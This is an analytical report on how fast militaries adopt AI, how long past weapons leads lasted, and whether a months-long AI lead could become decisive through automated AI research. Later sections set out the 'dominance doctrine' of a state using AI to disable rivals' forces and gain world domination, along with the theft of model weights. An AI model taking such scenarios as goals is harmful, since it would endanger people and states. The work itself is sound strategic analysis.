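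Ding's theory predicts that both the United States and China will need many years to turn AI models into military power, and that the state with more engineers and a stronger civilian industry will need fewer. The difference can be so large that a lag of a few months in models hardly matters. Russia, for example, took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

The theory doesn't settle which of the two countries will adopt faster. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would favour the United States. But the United States ranks only 24th in civilian AI adoption, at 28% against Singapore's 61%, according to Stanford figures in The Cipher Brief. Ding and Dafoe care more about the supply of engineers than the number of users, and the United States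 is probably stronger on that measure.

### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. He interviewed Pentagon officials, company staff and people with experience in Ukraine, and used autonomous drones as his case study. He also considers which obstacles a total war against an equal opponent would remove.

| Bottleneck | Example | Effect of a major war |
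|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, although units had begun leaving the drones at home | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed one small attack drone, one for the aircraft and one for its munition | Much faster |
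| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, where weapons cannot use Chinese parts | More output, but shortages of parts persist |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
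| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Still difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some delay remains |

Removing one bottleneck may save little time if the next one takes longer. The Navy could have eliminated the Fire Scout's year of early development and still waited six more years for clearance. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024, five years after clearing it.

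Skipping tests is also a poor way to shorten adoption time, which runs until forces use a system effectively, not just until they receive it. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. The cuts may speed up approvals, but commanders who distrust an untested system may put off installing it, as the warship captain did.

Some American programmes have been fast. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied an Iranian design, so it could skip much of the invention, and American forces did not have to change much about how they fight to use the drone.

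Steckler acknowledges that drones are among the hardest cases for adoption. Software needs no factory and is cheaper to test, so his examples exaggerate the delay for an intelligence or planning tool. They are a better guide to how long the armed forces would take to reorganise around AI. The US Army's attempt to digitise itself in the 1990s also involved mostly software and networks, and Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) write in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* that the change it brought "took another generation".

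### What a thirty-day deadline measures

The Department of War's January 2026 order made delivery within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying AI models. Hegseth, who signed it, told officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". The order also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and gave officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data.

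The Pentagon can sometimes meet the deadline. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* quotes an unnamed official who said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Google was already a supplier, so the Pentagon was updating a product it had connected earlier.

Adding suppliers took longer. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that versions of ChatGPT and Grok arrived around the end of August 2026, more than eight months later.

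The 30-day target measures access, which is only the first step in adoption, and a model that arrives on time may still be of limited use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate of a twelvefold difference in productivity between two places where that person can use a leading model.

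Many models also need a network connection to work. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so units can't build its models into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI for places where an enemy has cut communications, but the project is at an early stage. A headquarters with a secure connection could therefore have a new model within days while a unit whose communications are jammed has none.

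### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how depending on a supplier can slow adoption. Anthropic began supplying Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir in late 2024 and signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Claude was the first model of its kind approved for classified military networks.

Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", and the January order had told officials to put similar language into every AI contract within 180 days. At the end of February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work, according to Bloomberg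 Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

The disagreement was partly about who controls military decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Both descriptions can fit the same contract, since a ban on a category of weapon gives the vendor no say in individual missions but still limits what a commander can order.

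Replacing Claude was slow because staff had built their work around it. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the switch, hoping for a settlement. The head of one contractor warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

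The Pentagon moved faster than that. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that about 90% of its classified work was off Claude by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier. On 5 October, just over seven months after the order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. However, the National Security Agency was still allowed to use Mythos in August, when officials were testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks.

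The American lead in models is about seven months, so a delay of that length across a whole force could cancel it. The actual loss was smaller, because forces kept using Claude during the transition and other American companies offered models of similar quality. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT, while the staff Reuters had interviewed earlier preferred Claude. Neither account is based on a measured comparison, and Michael may have been biased because he was defending a policy.

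The legal position remains unsettled. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and a California judge found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

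Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design that would make switching models easier. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, enforces rules and keeps records, and commercial models would plug into it as replaceable parts. They have not tested the design. If it works, it should also shorten the time needed to adopt each later model, including those from the same supplier.

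### China's adoption time

China's main advantage may be military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian companies and research into military modernisation. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, says China designed the policy's institutions to get innovations into military service faster. The military can start using a commercial technique through a small purchase, and larger contracts and exercises can follow. For example, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is using DeepSeek's models to modernise its medical services, according to an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief. Military hospital software is close to its civilian equivalent, so this is an easy case and provides little evidence of how well the PLA can use such models in command or weapons.

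Private companies have won hundreds of PLA contracts, which fits the first step of this account, but outsiders cannot calculate from those contracts how long adoption takes. Dotterrer's argument that China can adopt AI quickly therefore depends on how China's institutions are designed, and the Pentagon's experience shows that results can fall far short of a design.

The PLA also has much less experience of war. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so few of its serving officers have seen how plans and equipment fail in combat. Exercises and lessons from Russia's war in Ukraine can fill part of the gap, but the PLA can't learn from another country's war which of its own units would misuse or ignore a tool.

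Experience also produces data, and the Department of War claims that two decades of operations have given it combat data "that no other military can replicate". Much of this data is hard to use. Steckler quotes an Army AI project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official who said that warships kept only a tiny share of the data they produced. Most of the operations were against insurgents, so the data is a weak guide to a naval war in the Pacific, and neither country has combat data from a war like that.

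Command may be the PLA's most difficult problem. Its tenders for decision software suggest that it has little confidence in its officers' judgement. That gives it a strong reason to adopt AI, but the same officers would have to recognise when the software is wrong. Political officers also share authority with commanders in PLA units, which could slow any change that moves decisions to software or to junior staff. But a centralised army can order every unit to use the same system, and it has fewer outside critics to persuade.

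These arguments do not show whether China adopts military AI faster or more slowly than the United States. With a seven-month lag in models, China would have to adopt a capability more than seven months faster to field it first. That is easy to imagine for a new drone, which might take the United States several years to field, but impossible for a software update that American forces start using within a month.

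### Ukraine's short cycles

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that it can now do so in as little as two weeks. This saves at least 11 months, more than the highest 2026 estimate of China's lag in models.

Cheap equipment makes this possible. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone, and a soldier told Steckler that when something fails, "we simply stop using it". The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

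Approval takes two weeks, but effective use takes longer. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months of training to be minimally useful. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because even drones with AI guidance need at least one person to fly them. Adopting a new type of drone with new pilots would take at least three and a half months if training began after approval. Experienced pilots could adopt a software update much faster.

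Some steps remain slow even in wartime. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukraine's best pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. Ukrainian leaders also resisted small piloted drones at first, and accepted them only after Russia had gained an early advantage with them. A state that counts on adapting as quickly as Ukraine once a war begins might suffer considerable losses before it does.

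### Does tempo or discovery decide?

Dotterrer argues that the advantage goes to whoever fields AI fastest, because nobody can keep the main ideas behind it secret for long. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where the physics is in textbooks but only nine states have obtained the materials and built a bomb. With AI, he writes, the scarce resources are computing power that works at the front, people who can adapt a model to a military task, and an organisation that acts quickly.

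He is especially worried about personnel. The Army trains selected officers in machine learning, but graduates of this programme have worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole. The four years they spend in it overlap with the time when they would otherwise hold the posts they need for promotion. Better models would not solve this adoption problem.

Anthropic, by contrast, expects states to field new AI capabilities in weeks. If both sides could do that, their adoption times would almost cancel out, the military lead would roughly equal the model lag, and discovery would decide who is ahead. If adoption takes years, a modest difference in adoption speed can outweigh the model lag, and Dotterrer is right. They therefore disagree about how long adoption takes, which depends on the use.

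| Use | Evidence on timing | Is fielding in weeks plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model from an existing supplier, for office work or summarising intelligence | Four days to integrate | Yes, where staff already use the tool |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Civilian defenders used Mythos soon after its limited release | Yes, for finding them; repairs take longer |
| Breaking into protected foreign networks | Officials were still testing Mythos four months after its announcement | Possible, but months are more likely |
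| AI guidance for drones already in service | Approval in as little as two weeks in Ukraine | Yes, in wartime |
| Different supplier's model in classified systems | About seven months for the whole Pentagon | Not with present systems |
| New cheap attack drone | Under a year for LUCAS | No |
| New uncrewed helicopter | Seven years from contract to clearance | No |
| A force reorganised around drones | The Army's attempts to team drones with helicopters date from 2006 | No |

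Anthropic's estimate is most convincing where the armed forces have already spent years building a platform that can use new models. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, older image-recognition software raised the number of targets that Maven users could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures don't measure how many targets were struck or how accurately they were chosen. A new model produced such a large gain because Palantir and the Pentagon had been building Maven since 2017. A state with a better model but no such platform would have to build one first.

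Discovery matters most in cyber operations. Small, expert teams carry them out, and much of the capability is in the model, so a few months' lead in models could give a state a real advantage for a few months. Tempo matters more for drones and for any use that requires new equipment, training or command arrangements. A state could therefore be seven months ahead of its rival in cyber operations but years behind it in drone warfare.

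## How long earlier military technology leads lasted

An analyst can estimate how long a military lead in AI will last by starting from a base rate, the typical length of similar past leads. The result depends on which cases the analyst includes, when they date the start of each lead, and what they decide the rival had to build to end it. Reasonable people can choose differently and get answers that are years apart.

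### Three kinds of duration

Sole possession is the period when one state has a technology and its rivals do not. Useful advantage is the period when the technology makes that state's forces more effective than a rival's. Political opportunity is the period when the state could use its advantage to get something from the rival, such as a concession the rival would otherwise refuse.

A state can gain an advantage from a technology that its rivals also have. A German engineer demonstrated a practical radar in 1904, and both Britain and Germany had early-warning radar by 1940. Britain gained far more from it in the Battle of Britain because it had connected its radar stations to control rooms that directed its fighters. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force thesis, compares radar with atomic weapons and stealth. It treats this kind of integration as one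 of four factors that determine how long an advantage lasts, along with secrecy, industrial capacity and political rivalry.

A state can also remain the only one with a technology after rivals have found a way to counter it. The United States was still the only state with stealth aircraft in March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 with a missile system that the Soviet Union had introduced in the 1960s. The loss did not end the American advantage, but it showed that an opponent could reduce that advantage without stealth aircraft of its own.

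Political opportunity is the hardest of the three to measure, and a useful advantage may not bring any. The Carnegie Endowment finds that AI gave the United States a useful advantage in the Iran war but no political opportunity.

### Six leads and their dates

The table shows how long only one state had each technology, because the dates for sole possession are the clearest. It gives two gaps for each technology, one ending when the main rival had any working version and the other when the rival had a version closer to the original.

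| Technology | Leader | Rival's first version | Gap in months | Closer equivalent | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 | First German battleship with turbines, August 1912 | 68 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 | First Soviet bomb dropped from an aircraft, October 1951 | 74, from Hiroshima |
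| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 | First Soviet two-stage design, November 1955 | 37 |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 | Same | About 60 |
| Stealth fighter | United States (F-22), December 2005 | China (J-20), September 2017 | 141 | None by the end of 2018 | More than 156 |
| Armed drone | United States, October 2001 | China, August 2014 | 154 | Same | 154 |

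With the loose definition, the gaps range from 9 to 154 months, with a median of 54.5 months (about four and a half years). With the strict definition, they range from 37 to more than 156 months, with a median of 71 months (about six years). Katja Grace (2014) reports shorter gaps of a few months to a few years in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Bostrom's cases include the space race, in which the gaps were very short.

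The length of the lead depends on the definition more for the hydrogen bomb than for the other technologies. The American lead was 37 months, but it falls to 9 if the Soviet device of August 1953 counts as equivalent, even though that device got much of its energy from fission and could not be scaled up like the American design. If the lead is instead measured by who first dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, the Soviet Union was six months ahead of the United States.

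The length of a lead also depends on the starting date chosen. Measuring the stealth lead from 1983, when the F-117 entered service, instead of from the F-22 lengthens it from about 12 years to 34. The median does not change, because stealth is already in the upper half of the list, but the top of the range more than doubles. The date used for Chinese armed drones, August 2014, is when a Chinese military drone fired missiles at a public exercise, but China may have had the capability earlier.

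If the American lead in large-scale AI targeting began in January 2024, the loose median would put a Chinese equivalent in mid-2028 and the strict median at the end of 2029. The loose range runs from October 2024 to November 2036. The base rate therefore gives reason to doubt claims that the lead will last six months or thirty years, but the range is too wide to support a claim about a particular year.

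Official forecasts have sometimes been wrong too. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The four older leads lasted five years or less on the loose definition, while the two recent ones lasted about twelve years. Copying may have become harder, but the rivals also changed. Germany and the Soviet Union had large arms industries and were racing against the leader, whereas China was much poorer when it began its stealth programme. Brow notes that an advantage lasts longer over a weak opponent than over a near-equal, and that the United States developed stealth for use against the Soviet Union but used it mainly against much weaker states.

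### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes the best-known argument that copying weapons has become harder. It challenges the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by copying others' research and avoiding their mistakes. This works only if the latecomer can easily build up the skills and factories it needs, and if the leader's knowledge spreads to it. Gilli and Gilli argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

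A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Civilian industry is also less help than it used to be. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to producing a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Today, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and few civilian factories work to the tolerances such an aircraft needs.

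Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million. A foreign country working from stolen blueprints would be in a worse position than the United States was.

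Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade when the Dreadnought appeared, and its naval leaders had ignored intelligence about the design. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

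China had much more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and it obtained wreckage of the F-117 that Serbia had shot down. It also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Yet the J-20 took about 20 years from the start of the programme to entering service, as long as the F-22, and it entered service with underpowered engines and design features that made it easier to detect. Gilli and Gilli estimate that copying saved 14 to 20%, although the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30%.

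The Gillis' verdict on the J-20 is now old, and China has since fitted the aircraft with better Chinese engines. Their comparison with the Dreadnought is also open to question. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies and that Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship first, so Germany was copying something unusually easy to copy. The article suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern comparison, and argues that states would not need export controls if complexity alone stopped technology from spreading. The Gillis' reply in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), stresses that modern weapons tolerate very little error, and that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine.

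The evidence shows that stolen designs did not let China skip the work of learning to build a stealth fighter, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The study compares one easy copy with one very hard one, so it cannot show how much longer copying takes for the average weapon.

### Which parts of military AI are easier to copy

Gilli and Gilli expect AI to be hard to copy too, because states will have to integrate it into complex weapons through trial and error. Horowitz expects military algorithms that stay close to civilian ones to be easy to copy, and cites railways, which spread quickly in the nineteenth century because of commercial demand. Algorithms also take much less computing power to run than to create. Horowitz notes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone could look identical to one flown by an algorithm, because only the software would differ.

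Software can be hard to copy, and the Gillis count it among the hardest parts of a modern fighter. The difficulty depends on how closely the software is tied to one machine. The F-35's flight software is of little use without an F-35, but a language model runs on any suitable set of chips. A trained model is also a finished product, so someone who steals its weights can run it the same day, whereas China still had to build an aircraft after stealing the designs.

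The history of open models supports this. Kyle Dotterrer writes for the Modern War Institute that outside developers produced improved versions of Meta's LLaMA within weeks of its weights leaking in March 2023. But he also calls the work of fitting a model to a military task "tacit, contextual, and organization-specific", and the Gillis agree with him about that work.

| Part of a military AI system | Ease of copying | Reason |
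|---|---|---|
| Training methods and trained models | Easy | Publications, open weights and theft pass on most of what a rival needs |
| Small drones with onboard guidance | Fairly easy | Commercial parts and short design cycles |
| Advanced chips | Hard to make, easier to obtain | Few factories can produce them, but rivals can buy, rent or smuggle them |
| Stealthy uncrewed aircraft | Hard | Engines, coatings and flight software |
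| Connections between models, sensors and weapons | Hard | Each force has different equipment, and much of the knowledge is tacit |
| Staff who know when to distrust the software | Hard | They learn mostly from experience |

An analyst should therefore use different base rates for different parts of military AI capability. The measured lag of a few months is the better guide for AI models. The stealth case is more relevant to a network that has to combine satellites, aircraft and missiles, though a rival that accepts a simpler network could have one much sooner.

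### What the nuclear monopoly was worth

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months and gained much less from this monopoly than its leaders had hoped. During that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning in July 1948, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept West Berlin supplied until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade.

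One reason is that the American nuclear arsenal was small. According to declassified figures, it held 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

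Soviet leaders also refused to behave as if they were weaker. The historian David Holloway argues that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to intimidate the Soviet Union and was determined not to give in. In Holloway's account, the monopoly probably made Moscow more careful about starting a war, but it also made Moscow less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

American leaders had their own reasons for restraint. They worried about the morality of using the bomb again and about how allies would react, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis calls "self-deterrence". *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, similarly argues that a surprise attack killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable if nobody could see it as self-defence. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends partly on what its holder is willing to do.

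One reader commenting on Grace's guide argues that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more weapons. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. The Harmon report supports the second reader, at least for the arsenal that existed in 1949. The monopoly may still have been valuable if it deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but historians cannot be sure that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

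The United States kept a useful advantage in nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended. At the end of 1950, it had about 300 and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. This lead did not stop China from sending its army to fight American forces in Korea that autumn.

The leading state could build up an AI arsenal faster than a nuclear one. A state with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model on the day it is ready, while the United States needed years to make its first hundred atomic bombs. But copies of a model don't supply the aircraft and munitions for a campaign or make a rival give in.

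### Where the base rate can mislead

Lists like the one above favour famous cases, and a technology often becomes famous because one side had it alone for a while, so near-ties are easy to forget. Britain and Germany put jet fighters into service within weeks of each other in 1944, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. Adding these two cases to the six lowers the loose median from 54.5 months to 41.5.

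Leaving out technologies that a rival never managed to copy, by contrast, lowers the median lead. Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt aircraft-carrier warfare and failed. That lead is easy to omit because it has no end date, but adding it to the original six raises the median to 60 months. Analysts should keep such cases and record them as "longer than" the period observed.

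The six cases also leave out failed innovations. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961, and its lead in that technology gave it no military advantage. The cases can therefore show how long a lead lasts once a technology works, but not how likely a new technology is to produce one. Some military uses of AI will probably fail in the same way, and nobody can yet say which.

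Rivals also often respond with countermeasures instead of copies. Gilli and Gilli point out that a countermeasure can cancel an enemy's advantage without giving its user the same capability. Air-defence missiles, for example, can keep stealth bombers away but can't carry out bombing raids. China could reduce the value of American AI targeting by using decoys, jamming communications or moving its launchers more often. It could do this without having a comparable system, so a table of sole possession would still show an American lead.

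AI may not be comparable to any of these six cases, because they are all particular weapons or vehicles and AI is a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe compared the military effects of electricity with those of submarines because of this difference. If they are right that the military with the stronger civilian industry gains most from such a technology, a rival could copy individual AI systems within months and still fall behind overall.

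*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether a lead in AGI would last, states that commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery. It also considers whether an early lead in AI could compound instead. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's rate of progress would depend on how far ahead it already was, which was not true of leads in battleships, bombs or stealth fighters.

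## Whether a short lead could become decisive

No earlier lead in battleships, bombs or stealth aircraft gave its holder lasting control over its main rivals. Some writers expect AI to be different. They think a lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage because AI can help build better AI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". A state with such an advantage could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, which is much harder than winning one war.

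### The case for a decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that a short lead could become decisive from its supporters' writings, and calls it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems take over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on how fast people can think. The first state to reach this point improves its AI faster than its rivals, so its lead grows. It then uses its AI to design weapons, break into enemy networks and run automated factories. Eventually it can disable its rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons, while suffering little harm itself. It can also shut down their AI programmes so that nobody catches up.

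Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. If AI progress accelerates sharply, he writes, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He compares the effect of such a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

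The Gulf War comparison is better evidence that a lead of years could be decisive than that a lead of months could be. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in 1991, but a seven-month lead would equal less than six years. To match the 1991 gap, a seven-month lead would require progress 34 to 51 times as fast as normal. The claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends mostly on a few specific abilities, such as hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces. The comparison is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

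### What seven months is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the follower's capability.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 5 times |
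| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times |

Capability here means something countable, such as the amount of research a country's AI systems can do in a day. Having 128 times as much of it doesn't make a country 128 times as strong in war.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that the gap must keep growing, because the follower can speed up too. Suppose both countries double their capability every six months and the follower is seven months behind. In month 0 the leader automates its research and begins to double every month. By month 7 it is 128 times as capable as the follower. The follower then automates its research and also doubles every month, so the ratio stays at 128.

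If the leader's rapid growth ends in month 12 because the easy improvements have run out, the follower narrows the gap, and by month 19 the leader's advantage is back to 2.2 times. The lag was seven months throughout, but for five of those months the leader had an enormous advantage. Such a lead becomes decisive only if the leader uses it in time, either to defeat the follower or to stop it from repeating the process.

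### Could AI research speed up that much?

Researchers call this kind of runaway progress an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic version as a software feedback loop in which AI designs better AI. This version matters most for a short lead because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

Computing power may still hold it back. Researchers have to test new ideas, tests use chips, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

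Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the research labour that AI supplies, all measured relative to today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the speed of progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however many AI researchers a laboratory has.

Software is only part of AI progress. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms account for at least half of it. The speed limits convert roughly as follows if algorithms account for exactly half, the other half continues at its present pace, and capability now doubles every six months.

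| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress | Shortest overall doubling time | Advantage from a 7-month lag at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 4 months | 3.4 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 1.8 months | 15 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 11 days | More than 600,000 times |

Each row is an upper limit that assumes unlimited AI labour and seven months at full speed. The middle row uses a value of ρ that Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson considers −0.2 to 0 more likely for AI research. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research, and a modest change in its assumed value moves the estimate from a useful advantage to an extremely large one.

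Davidson gives several reasons for expecting a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing. Studies of factories measure what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. And algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it could ten years ago. The main counterargument is that new ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory may need more experiments for each advance.

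Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute, within a year and without new hardware. At that pace, the equivalent compute would double about every three weeks, and a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 800 times. The range is his own judgement, and he calls the analysis a rough research note.

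AI systems were already doing some research by 2025. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) mentions a Sakana AI system that wrote a machine-learning paper on its own and had it accepted at a workshop. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on whether such help shortens the doubling time or widens the gap between competitors.

So far, AI assistance with AI research has done little to make a given lead more valuable or to widen the gap between developers. A 2025 estimate by the research group METR, cited by Amadori and colleagues, found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. Mozilla's figure for closed models in September 2026 was 5.5 months. If the two estimates are comparable, a model seven months ahead can now complete tasks 2.4 times as long as its rival can, up from twice as long. The gap between the best closed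 and open-weight models on Epoch AI's index narrowed during 2026. AI assistance may so far have mainly offset the growing difficulty of the research. Faster progress inside companies could also take months to show in public scores.

### Could the leader stay ahead?

A decisive advantage may require a much larger lead than any state has had in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI may improve through many small steps, none of which is decisive. For example, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Mateusz adds that being much stronger doesn't guarantee control, since the United States failed to achieve its political aims in Vietnam and Afghanistan against far weaker opponents.

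Theft could remove most of the lead in a day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. A company at level 5 could resist a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. No measure would raise a company even to level 4 within a few months. If the follower in the earlier example stole the leader's model in month 10, the 128-fold gap in models would disappear, though a leader with more chips could still run more copies.

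Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to steal American models or the methods behind them unless laboratories quickly improved their security. He thought China could then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. On his account, a lead of months could decide the outcome only if the leader could protect its models.

A state that expected a decisive advantage could keep its best models private, which would make it harder for rivals to catch up through legal imitation. The short lags measured on public models are therefore weak evidence of how quickly rivals would catch up if the leader stopped releasing its models. A rival shut out might try sabotage or an attack on data centres instead.

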